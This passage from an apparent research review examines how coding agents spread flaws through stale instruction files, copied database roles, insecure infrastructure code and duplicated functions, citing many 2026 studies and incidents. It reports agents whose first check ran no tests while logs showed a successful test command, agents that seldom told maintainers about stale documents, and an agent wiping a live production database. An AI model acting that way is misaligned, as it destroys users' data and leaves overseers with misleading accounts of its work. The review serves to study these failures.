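Agents used an outdated line when their task led them to it. Every task in the first group ended with running tests, while no task in the last group required the file that the line named. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. In Xu and Wu's projects, by contrast, stale rules led Codex CLI to break working code. A missing folder shows that the document is wrong, but an outdated convention produces no error, because code that prints its messages still runs.

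The stale test command interfered with validation. It pointed to a folder that the project's developers had moved, so it found no tests to run. The agents had shortened the command's output by passing it through a second program, and the shell reported that second program's success. In 19 of 40 runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The agent later found the right folder, but a log of its tool calls would still show the empty check as a successful test command. In an exploratory comparison, Sonnet also needed about 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one.

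Mehtiyev and colleagues treat the stale line as a debt. Correcting it takes one edit, while leaving it in place can add a few steps to every later session. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs. They mentioned the problem in the final reply in only 21 of those runs, and never proposed correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents did what the user asked, which was to fix a bug, but the maintainer often had no way to learn that the document was wrong.

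Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated convention file rather than leaving it in place. For commands and folders, correction works better than deletion. After the researchers removed the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of the runs, and Sonnet needed as many tool calls without a test command as with the outdated one.

### How often the documents are wrong

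In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the instruction files of open-source projects. Their program could not find 5.3% of the paths. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors, since many of the others were examples or paths outside the repository. The estimate for READMEs was 3.5%.

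Most references can be correct even when a sizable minority of projects has at least one that is outdated. Xu and Wu, like Mehtiyev and colleagues, cite a figure from an automated checker, which flagged outdated references in 23% of 356 repositories. This figure seems to clash with Ghimire and Damian's result because it counts repositories, while theirs counts references. In their own data, 28% of projects had at least one path that the program could not find.

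When developers moved or deleted a file named in an instruction file, they corrected 61% of the affected references, mostly in the same commit. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Teams seem to either fix a reference during the change that breaks it or leave it for a long time. Large projects also have outdated instructions. Xu and Wu found that an agent instruction file at Supabase, a database platform, still listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the team had moved its dashboard to version 19.

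Rules about code structure were less accurate than paths. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules that restrict which parts of a program may use which others, or which parts may use an outside library. The code already broke at least 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One instruction file banned a Go data-handling library from "business code" that already imported it in 107 places.

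Many of these rules describe how the team wants the code to be, so they are not outdated even though the code still breaks them. One project banned a user-interface library that the team was removing, and the number of imports that broke the rule later fell from 132 to 74. An agent that always follows existing code would add new uses of the library while the team was trying to remove the old ones.

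### Saying which source prevails

Neither "follow the document" nor "follow the code" is therefore a safe general rule. Xu and Wu point to a more useful distinction, between a description of the code and a rule for the agent. An agent can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the files. A rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" isn't wrong just because code breaks it.

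Developers tend to write descriptions as commands, which often hides this distinction. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a rule the code does not yet follow should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the online shop, the entry might read: "New services get their own database role. The five existing services still use `shop_admin` until we replace it. Do not copy them." An agent or a new employee could then see why the code differs from the rule.

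A program can mechanically check whether each path in an instruction file exists and reject code that breaks a rule about imports. Mehtiyev and colleagues also suggest that harnesses warn about missing paths when they load a file, and that agents treat a run with no tests as a failure. They did not test these safeguards.

An agent reviews documentation less reliably if it sees only one file. In a case study in *Context-as-AI-Service* (2026), an agent reviewed the comments in about 900 lines of code. It found five undocumented methods and wrote comments for them, but it flagged no existing comment as wrong. With a tool that retrieved evidence from other files, it also found two factual errors and two incomplete comments. One error was a reference to a method that developers had since renamed.

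Wikis and operating manuals kept outside the repository may have no code to check them against. A date shows when someone last confirmed a page, and a named owner gives readers someone to ask. These are sensible precautions, but none of the experiments above tested whether they keep documents accurate or make agents' suggestions safer.

### The Amazon retail incident

The experiments measure passed tests, conventions followed, tool calls and cost, but not whether poor documentation leads to more outages, data loss or security holes in production. Gloaguen and colleagues explicitly leave security to future work. There are individual incidents, including one at Amazon in which an outdated document contributed to a failure, although a person made the decision.

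*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During the longest, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. In a separate incident on March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* repeats a Business Insider report that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor.

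In a published rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki." Amazon called this a user error and said its own systems had let the error spread further than they should have. It did not say which incident this was, what the tool advised, or what the wiki page contained.

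AI had a larger role in the internal documents, as the press described them. A briefing note for a meeting on March 10 described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of their characteristics, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The note and Amazon's statement partly concern different periods, since the note described a pattern that began in the third quarter of the previous year and the statement covered a few outages within one week. But Amazon's description of a single AI-related incident is still hard to reconcile with the Business Insider report unless both refer to the events of March 2, which Amazon has not confirmed.

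Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) repeated this report, along with Amazon's reply that the meeting was a regular weekly review. In its rebuttal, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

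Later reports described a broader measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems, and NDTV reported that engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. If those requirements applied to every change, they would not contradict Amazon's denial, which concerned only engineers working with AI tools. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes ever took effect.

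According to Amazon, the AI tool only gave advice, and an engineer acted on it without catching the error. To catch it, the engineer or a senior colleague asked to sign off would have needed to know that the wiki was outdated or to check the advice against another source. The source of the advice may also have been hard to see. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents cited the instruction file before first using its outdated path in only 2 of 133 runs. If the assistant had shown the page behind its advice and the date that page was last reviewed, the engineer would at least have had a reason to check.

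## How fragile configurations spread in infrastructure code

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in files that a tool uses to build them. Terraform creates cloud resources, Ansible sets up software on servers, and Kubernetes runs programs across many machines. Applying a change to one of these files may open a network port or put a permission into effect in production.

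Coding agents now write many changes to infrastructure code. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure files. Before May 2025, fewer than 100 a month showed traces of a coding agent. In May 2026, 8,057 of about 35,400 did.

### Why settings differ from program code

A test of program code usually calls a function and compares the result with the expected one. A permission to delete a table produces no result to compare until something tries to delete it, so teams seldom write tests for such permissions. Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) had to write their own tests for *SWE-InfraBench*, a set of infrastructure tasks for language models, because most open-source infrastructure projects lacked comprehensive ones.

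The reasons for a setting are often missing. Barrak and colleagues confirmed 114 configuration "smells", patterns that often signal a problem, and found a stated reason for only 28 of them, such as a compliance rule that required one team to keep its logs for a year. For the other 86, an agent reading the files could not tell whether the setting was deliberate or an oversight.

A bad setting can also work for years. A missing timeout does no harm until another service stops responding, nor does an open port until an attacker finds it. In the meantime, the setting's long record of working makes it look safe to copy, and several services may come to depend on it.

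### Common kinds of fragile configuration

A wildcard permission uses an asterisk in place of a list, as in "any action on any table". Developers have a practical reason to write one, since an overly broad permission doesn't cause the immediate errors that an overly narrow one does. The asterisk also covers anything added later, so if the shop adds a table of card details next year, every program with the wildcard can read it. Broad permissions are common enough that an agent will often find one to copy. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it covered.

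An open network rule allows connections from any address on the internet, usually written `0.0.0.0/0`. A developer may add one for an afternoon to find out why a service can't connect to its database. The connection then works, and nothing prompts anyone to remove the rule. While the rule remains, an attacker who obtains the database password can use it from anywhere.

Anyone who can read a repository, including an agent, can read a password hard-coded in its files, and the password stays in the project's history after someone deletes the line. If several services share the password, the database's log can't show which of them issued a command. The team also has to update every service when the password changes, which gives them a reason to put off changing it. Agents add another way for secrets to leak. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026),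 debug messages were the largest source of leaked secrets in one analysis of add-on skills for agents, because whatever a program prints goes into the model's context.

Some configurations are fragile because a line is missing. A program without a timeout waits indefinitely for a service that has stopped responding, and each waiting request holds memory and a connection. Under heavy traffic, these requests pile up until the waiting program fails too. Deletion protection, which makes a cloud provider reject requests to delete a database, is another line that is easy to leave out. Terraform cannot make certain changes to an existing resource, so it deletes the resource and creates a new one. A database replaced this way is empty. Deletion protection blocks the replacement, but not commands that delete tables inside the database.

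Teams make test environments resemble production because otherwise the tests would prove little. The resemblance becomes dangerous when the two environments also share credentials or have names that are hard to tell apart. A test command with one wrong address can then reach live data.

### The reporting service's database role

In the online shop from the first section, an agent gave a new reporting service the `shop_admin` role that five older services already used. In shortened Terraform code, the existing role, the copied setting and a narrower alternative might look like this:

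```hcl
# Existing role, written when the shop had one service
resource "mysql_grant" "shop_admin" {
  user       = "shop_admin"
  database   = "shop"
  table      = "*"
  privileges = ["ALL PRIVILEGES"]
}

# Reporting service, with the setting copied from billing
db_user = "shop_admin"

# Narrower role (a second block does the same for "refunds")
resource "mysql_grant" "reporting_orders" {
  user       = "reporting"
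  database   = "shop"
  table      = "orders"
  privileges = ["SELECT"]
}
```

With the copied setting, an error in a sixth service can reach every table, whereas the narrower role only lets that service read two tables.

| Event in the reporting service | With `shop_admin` | With `reporting` |
|---|---|---|
| A cleanup command runs on the live database | It can empty or delete any table | The database refuses the command |
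| An attacker injects database commands | The attacker can read, change or delete every table | The attacker can read two tables |
| The password leaks | Every table is exposed, and the team must update six services | Two tables are exposed, and the team must update one service |
| A query reads ten years of orders | It may slow down the checkout | It may slow down the checkout |

The last row is the same in both columns because a permission controls what a program can do, not how long it can run. A time limit on queries or a separate copy of the data would address that hazard.

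The copied setting is one line and works immediately. The narrower role needs a new user, a new password and two blocks of permissions, and the service fails if the author omits a table from the permissions. An agent that judges its work by whether the report runs has little reason to choose the narrower role.

### Infrastructure code written from scratch

Most experiments ask a model to write a configuration without showing it a repository. They measure the model's own habits, not copying.

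Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave 100 deployment tasks to nine models in 12 configurations, then ran three security scanners on their files and on 634 templates written by people. For files of similar size, the scanners gave 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource (such as a server, storage bucket or network rule) for the models' files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with 20 or more, though the difference in the larger files could be due to chance. Among the named categories, network settings had the most warnings, followed by identity and access.

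These ratios are limited evidence of models' defaults because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote login. Without those prompts, every configuration still drew at least 2.4 times as many warnings as the human templates. Only 15 prompts left security entirely to the model, too few for a reliable estimate. About half of the warnings with a severity grade were low or informational. The human templates came from three public collections that included reference examples, which may be tidier than a typical company's files.

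Many of the generated files would not have worked, since only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models in Shaw's test were valid. Shaw attributes this to the complex tasks, but 60 of the 100 tasks involved a single service, so many of the simple files must also have failed. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) explains that a Terraform file has to match the cloud provider's current version and refer correctly to other resources. It also cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 solved 86.6% of a set of Python tasks but only 19.4% of Terraform tasks.

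Valid Terraform files can still be insecure. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks in Amazon's cloud. GPT-5.4 produced valid files 85.3% of the time. When the prompt did not mention security, almost none of any model's valid files passed either of two security scanners. When the prompt listed the required settings in detail, 92.5% of the Claude Opus model's valid files passed one scanner, Trivy, and 23.1% passed a stricter one, Checkov. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 16.4% and 1.4%. With the detailed prompt, the problems Checkov reported most often were missing event notifications and missing copies in a second region. Many storage buckets need neither, so a failed scan doesn't always indicate a security risk.

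The results for Ansible are similar. Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, asked 16 models, most of them from 2025, to set up the Tomcat web server. Every model's code contained security smells. None used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords or wrote comments within the code, and six set no file permissions. Only one model's security score was above the average for the whole sample, which included 119 human-written setups. Each model wrote one setup for this comparison, so the figures are rough. Four models produced compliant code when the prompt included best practices and a security benchmark's rules. The best reached 95% to 100% compliance, compared with 23% to 43% for human-written code.

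### Agents' changes to existing projects

Studies of pull requests show what agents do in real repositories, where they can read the existing files. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 945 build files, which tell a tool how to assemble a program, in 387 agent pull requests. A scanner found no smells in 824 of them before or after the change. Of the rest, agents added smells to 66, removed them from 31 and left old ones in place in 24. The most common new smell was a wildcard in a version number, which lets a build pick up a library version that the team hasn't tested. Five of the 364 new smells were hard-coded credentials, but in one project Copilot moved existing credentials out of a build script.

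Deployment workflows have a similar weakness because they often run third-party components using a version label that the component's owner can point to different code. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, recommends naming the exact commit instead and treating all workflow files as security-critical.

A successful run reveals little about these hazards, since an over-broad permission, for example, would not make it fail. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that automated runs succeeded 75.6% of the time when agents had changed build and deployment workflows and 74.9% when they hadn't.

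Configuration changes can also arrive in the same pull request as application code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that about 4.5% of merged agent pull requests from June and July 2025 changed both. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these mixed changes were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

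Barrak and colleagues found that agent pull requests submitted under a developer's name broadened permissions in 14.2% of cases, compared with 9.8% for human pull requests, but the evidence was too uncertain to establish a difference. Among agent pull requests that extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions. Some extensions need new permissions, so this figure helps identify which changes to check but doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes.

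The researchers also matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period, and checked them for six smells that concern waste and maintenance rather than security. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. Terraform keeps a record of the resources it has built, and the most common smell was storing that record on a local disk. A colleague or agent on another computer then lacks the record and may try to build the same resources again.

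### Whether agents copy fragile settings

None of these studies planted a flaw in a repository and measured whether it reappeared in an agent's new configuration, as Sun and colleagues did with program code. *SWE-InfraBench* came close, since it gave models entire repositories and asked for 100 edits. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of them, though newer models have probably done better. But the study tested whether the edits worked, not whether they repeated existing flaws. The claim that agents spread fragile configurations by copying them therefore rests mainly on inference from program code.

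There are some hints of this in infrastructure code itself. In half of their runs, Vargas and colleagues added one secure example to the prompt. The three large models copied its structure, including variables without default values, so 37 to 52 fewer of each model's 255 files passed Terraform's planning step. The example barely changed how many files passed the security scanners.

The smells Barrak and colleagues found also clustered by repository. In 95 of the matched pairs, both the agent and the person introduced a smell, compared with about 28 expected by chance. Agents and people both copying from shared files would explain this, but so would a burst of new infrastructure in one project, because creating infrastructure produced far more smells than any other kind of change.

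It is reasonable to infer that bad examples spread in infrastructure code as they do in program code. Sun and colleagues found that bad examples had the largest effect in tasks where agents had to read the surrounding code. Adding a service is usually such a task, because the agent has to read the existing files to learn the names of networks, databases and roles. Infrastructure code also has fewer tests and comments that might contradict a bad example.

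However, the models tested by Shaw and by Konala and colleagues wrote insecure settings without seeing any repository. An over-broad permission in a new file may therefore come from the model's training rather than from a neighboring file. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare paired repositories that differ only in their existing settings, because counting such permissions isn't enough.

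### A production database in the place of a test one

A case from July 2026 shows the harm that can follow when production can be used as a test environment. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the developer, who wrote on Reddit that Claude Code wiped "my entire database" within ten minutes. The developer had built the project with earlier models, which "never wiped my database".

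The fullest account is a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The report relies on the developer's post, so there is no independent record of what happened.

The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that updates a database by applying a folder of saved changes called migrations. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma used a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

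The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The migrations folder was out of date and did not include two of the tables, so those disappeared completely. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The mistake was easy to make because a live database and a disposable one have the same kind of address, and Prisma treated the database as disposable because of the parameter that held its address. Neither account mentions a separate test database. If there was none, the agent may have filled in a required value with the only address it had, rather than confusing two databases. The command's name was also misleading, since "diff" normally means a comparison that changes nothing. A person or program that approved only harmless-looking commands could easily have let it through.

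A clearer name for the production database might have helped the agent notice the error. A credential that could read the production tables but not delete them would have stopped the command even if the agent had missed the error. OWASP gives stricter advice that agents should have no access to production credentials from a development environment.

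## What builds up over many changes

Five services in the online shop used the `shop_admin` role before an agent wrote the reporting service, and now six do. The next agent that adds a service will find one more example to follow. Code that a team accepts becomes context for later changes, so one copied flaw could lead to more copies.

Sun and colleagues suggest this feedback loop but did not test it. They argue that one vulnerable piece of code can start it, whether the code comes from an inexperienced developer, a weaker model or an attacker. More capable agents may then repeat the flaw, so that the least careful contributor sets the standard for everyone. How far flaws spread depends on how strongly agents copy existing code and how many flaws the team removes.

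### A simple model of copying

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol's results from the C and C++ experiment, in which 9% of its programs failed when the similar existing code was secure and 58% when it was insecure. If we count every failure as vulnerable code and assume that the failure rate rises linearly with *u*, the share of existing examples that are vulnerable, then the vulnerable share of new code is 0.09 + 0.49*u*.

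New code raises *u* if it is worse than the existing code and lowers *u* if it is better. The share stops changing when the two are equally bad:

*u* = 0.09 + 0.49*u*, so *u* = 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%.

The table shows how the share changes if agents replace all the examples every round. In the last column, checks catch and correct half of the new flaws before the team accepts the code.

| Round | All secure at start | All vulnerable at start | All vulnerable at start, with checks |
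|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 58% | 29% |
| 2 | 13% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | 16% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 17% | 22% | 6% |
| Resting point | 18% | 18% | 6% |

In this model, copying doubles the vulnerable share from 9% to 18%, where it levels off. Each flaw leads to about half a new flaw in the next round and a quarter in the round after that, so the chain dies out. The total number of flaws still grows as the project grows.

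Checks that stop half of new flaws lower the long-run level of flaws by two-thirds, from 18% to 6%, because later agents can't copy the flaws that were stopped.

Real projects keep most of their old code, which makes the change much slower. If agents only add code, the amount of similar code has to grow about fourfold to close half the distance to the resting point. A project that began with only secure examples would then be about 9% vulnerable, and one that began with only vulnerable examples would still be nearly 60% vulnerable. A team with insecure code would therefore gain much more by repairing it than by waiting for better code to dilute it. Repairs would also lower the resting point, an effect the model doesn't include.

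The straight line is the weakest assumption, because a line between 9% and 58% can't produce a runaway. Agents might instead follow the majority, writing 9% vulnerable code when most examples are secure and 58% when most are not. The model would then have two stable levels, and a project would stay near one or the other depending on whether most of its code was secure at the start. Sun and colleagues did not measure how agents respond to different mixes of secure and insecure examples, so nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

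The C and C++ tasks also favored copying. If we instead use the same model's 12.5-point gap from the backend tasks, copying would raise the resting point by about a seventh, not double it. Some of the failures were programs that did not build, rather than vulnerabilities.

### Copied flaws and duplicated functions

A copied flaw makes new code wrong from the start. Agents can also write their own version of a function the project already has. Both versions may be correct at first, but problems begin when someone changes only one of them.

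Suppose the shop's billing service has a function that adds up a day's refunds. The agent that writes the reporting service doesn't find it and writes another. A year later, the shop starts paying some refunds as gift cards, and a developer changes the billing function to leave those out. The weekly report still includes them, so its total no longer matches the accounts. No test fails, because the tests for the reporting function still check for the old rule. The next agent that needs a refund total will find two functions that return different totals and may copy the outdated one.

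*More Code, Less Reuse* reports that agents tend to repeat existing logic in different words. These duplicates are easy to miss because a text search that would find pasted code may not find them. The researchers studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to score how closely each new function resembled each existing one in meaning, and recorded the highest score in each pull request. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, after a tool had excluded functions that were only moved or renamed. The difference came mainly from scores in the middle of the scale, which fits functions that resemble existing ones without being exact copies.

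The result comes from one repository, and a high score doesn't prove that the agent could have reused the older function, because two functions may look alike when they do similar but separate jobs. Agents' and people's changes differed little on standard measures of size and complexity, so a team that tracks only those measures would not notice the duplication.

### Agents working on their own earlier changes

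Most tests of coding agents start every task from code that people wrote. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent continues from its own work. They took 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once from code where the developers had done the earlier tasks and once from code where the agent had done them. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

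Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps.

The table uses a stricter standard, under which the new task's tests and all earlier tests must pass.

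| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole disadvantage came from code that already failed earlier tests. The 1.9% is low partly because an inherited failure counts against the agent unless the agent repairs it. But agents starting from failing code also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. When an agent's earlier code passed its tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The researchers also looked for properties that made agents' code harder to build on, such as its size or the number of other parts that depended on it, and found none.

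One of their examples shows the feedback loop in two steps. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to make a library read a software patch from a piece of text. It split the text into lines and dropped the line endings, so its change failed the hidden tests. The next task required the same conversion elsewhere. The agent found its earlier code and reused the method, so the second change failed for the same reason. When it started from the developers' code instead, the agent solved the second task.

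The experiment had no validation stage. The agents could not see the tests, and their failed changes stayed in the repository. A team that runs good tests before merging would have rejected many of those changes, so its loss would probably be smaller than the experiment's 5.6 points.

Code that passes its tests can still cause trouble later, though. In another sequence, the agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined the names missing from Python 3 for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on the missing names, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task with the agent's version. The tests also checked functionality rather than security, so Pan and colleagues' result for passing code does not conflict with Sun and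 colleagues'.

### Facts that an edit depends on

An agent can also break a project because it lacks a fact from another file. Mohammadi and colleagues define *coherence debt* as the number of facts that an edit depends on but that are in neither the agent's recent context nor the model's memory. Despite the name, they measured it at the moment of an edit, not as something that builds up in a project over months.

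Within a task, the damage added up but did not compound. In the experiment with missing values described earlier, each missing value made only the tests that relied on it fail, however many values were missing. The length of a session mattered little. In seven trials, an agent received sixteen rules and then up to 96 unrelated tasks, and it followed every rule throughout.

Duplicated functions probably increase this kind of debt. Anyone who changes the billing service's refund rule needs to know that the reporting service has its own version, and each further version is one more thing to know about. This is an inference, since the study did not cover successive changes by different agents. Also, on problems from real repositories, the study's measure of which related files an agent had read predicted success no better than chance, possibly because the models already knew those projects.

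### Projects before and after they adopt agents

*Technical debt* is the extra work that a shortcut causes later. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources on technical debt in AI-assisted development and concludes that language models often worsen familiar problems in code, design and documentation. It also describes "fast-integration debt", which arises when a team accepts generated code faster than it can check or understand it. But 73 of the sources were blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar material, so the review is better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how much debt there is. It found no standard benchmark for measuring debt from AI-written code.

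Two studies measured how open-source projects changed after adopting AI tools, and compared them with similar projects that had not, to separate the tools' effect from trends that affected all projects. Both studies counted warnings from a code-checking program and scored complexity, meaning how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. A further analysis suggested that these increases then slowed the projects down. Half of the adopters had three or fewer contributors, so the figures may not apply to large company teams.

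*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to agents that open their own pull requests. The table gives the average change after a project's first such pull request.

| Measure | No earlier sign of an AI editor (401 projects) | Already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +18% | +19%* |
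| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +8%* | −1%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Projects that already used an AI editor gained almost no speed from agents, yet their code still became more complex. The estimates account for codebase size, so growth alone doesn't explain the increase. However, complexity had begun to rise two months before the first agent pull request, so agents cannot have caused all of the increase.

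The small changes in duplicated lines may not contradict the crewAI result, because a count of repeated text can miss a function that an agent has rewritten with different code. Agarwal and colleagues see complexity, rather than copying and pasting, as the main source of the added debt.

Teams vary around these averages. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the same projects by whether they had committed instruction files or other settings for AI tools. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them, while the number of commits grew in both groups. A team that writes down its rules may also review and test more carefully, so the files may not have caused the difference. In a separate set of company repositories, teams never modified 74% of these files after committing them, so those files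 are likely to go out of date.

### What happens to agents' code after a merge

Project averages can't show whether the agents' own code causes the later work. Two studies followed individual changes, and at first sight they disagree.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, and followed merged changes for 90 days. No agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's code. A search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Reversals later followed 11.5% of people's merged pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another agent.

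In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They too found no significant difference in how often later commits changed agents' and people's lines, but the reasons for the changes differed. Agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate, mostly for bugs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A scanner also gave agents' commits 14% more security warnings per line, and 51% more of the most severe ones.

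The two studies therefore agree that agents' code doesn't need more upkeep overall. Kraishan did not separate bug fixes from other follow-up work, so a higher share of fixes could have gone unnoticed. Kraishan also counted later commits to the most-changed file and divided them by the size of the pull request, which makes large changes appear to need less upkeep. The latest pull requests are from July 2025, so they provide little evidence about current agents. Neither study assigned tasks at random, and teams may give agents simpler or better-defined work.

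Xia and Miller also provide the most direct evidence that flaws build up. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. The increase was similar when they counted only people's commits, so people did some of the repair work. Accumulating flaws would produce this pattern, but so could a period of rapid development that brought both more agent code and more bugs. Xia and Miller did not test whether the later bugs resembled the earlier ones, so their results cannot establish that copying caused them.

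Agents made nearly half of the later changes to agents' lines, so they had many chances to read and repeat earlier agents' work. Agents' lines also needed changing more often, relative to people's, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in that share.

### Agents that reduce debt

The same loop can spread good examples, so an agent that cleans up old code also improves the context for later agents.

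Agents already do much of this work, which is called *refactoring* when it reorganizes code without changing what the code does, for example by splitting a long function or merging two that do the same job. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents to Java projects and found that 26.1% were explicitly meant as refactoring. The refactoring slightly reduced the code's size and complexity but did not consistently reduce the number of known design and implementation problems.

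A more specific request may help. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) explains that without concrete goals, models default to a general notion of clean code. An agent told to "tidy up the services" might rename variables and shorten functions in all six of the shop's services but leave `shop_admin` in place. A request to give each service its own database role specifies what to fix.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* also cites evidence that models refactoring code break it less often when people find it easy to read. The confusing, undocumented parts of a project, which most need refactoring, may therefore be the riskiest to hand to an agent.

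## Checking proposed code before a person reviews it

A copied flaw becomes an example for later changes only if the team accepts it. When an agent opens a pull request, a server usually runs several checks before a colleague reads the code, including static analysis, which searches code for known faults without running it. Copied flaws are hard to catch this way because the original code has usually passed the same checks.

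| Check | What goes in | What it can detect | Copied flaws it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Source code | Syntax errors, missing names, mismatched types | Any flaw in valid code, such as a missing bounds check |
| Tests | The program and chosen inputs | Wrong results for those inputs | Flaws that no test triggers |
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | Known faulty patterns, such as a database query built from user input | Flaws specific to the project, such as a service using the wrong role |
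| Dependency scanning | Names and versions of outside libraries | Versions with published vulnerabilities | Flaws in the team's own code, including code copied out of a library |
| Secret scanning | Changed files and sometimes their history | Text that looks like a key or password | Over-broad permissions, which contain no secret |
| Review by a second model | The change and often the repository | Logic errors and missing safeguards | Bad conventions that the model takes to be correct |

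The simplest checks, compiling and running the code, are still worth doing. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyzes 86,726 programs by seven models that failed to compile or crashed when run, and reports that even the largest models often made simple mistakes. But compiling doesn't catch every mistake, since the OpenSC routine that an agent copied without its bounds check compiled without trouble.

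Agents sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and OWASP warns that attackers register malicious packages under those names. A dependency scanner that relies on published vulnerabilities may have no record of a newly registered package. OWASP suggests blocking packages below a minimum age.

In the online shop, the reporting service could pass all six checks. A scanner might flag the wildcard in the definition of `shop_admin`, but the pull request only adds a line that names the role.

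### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

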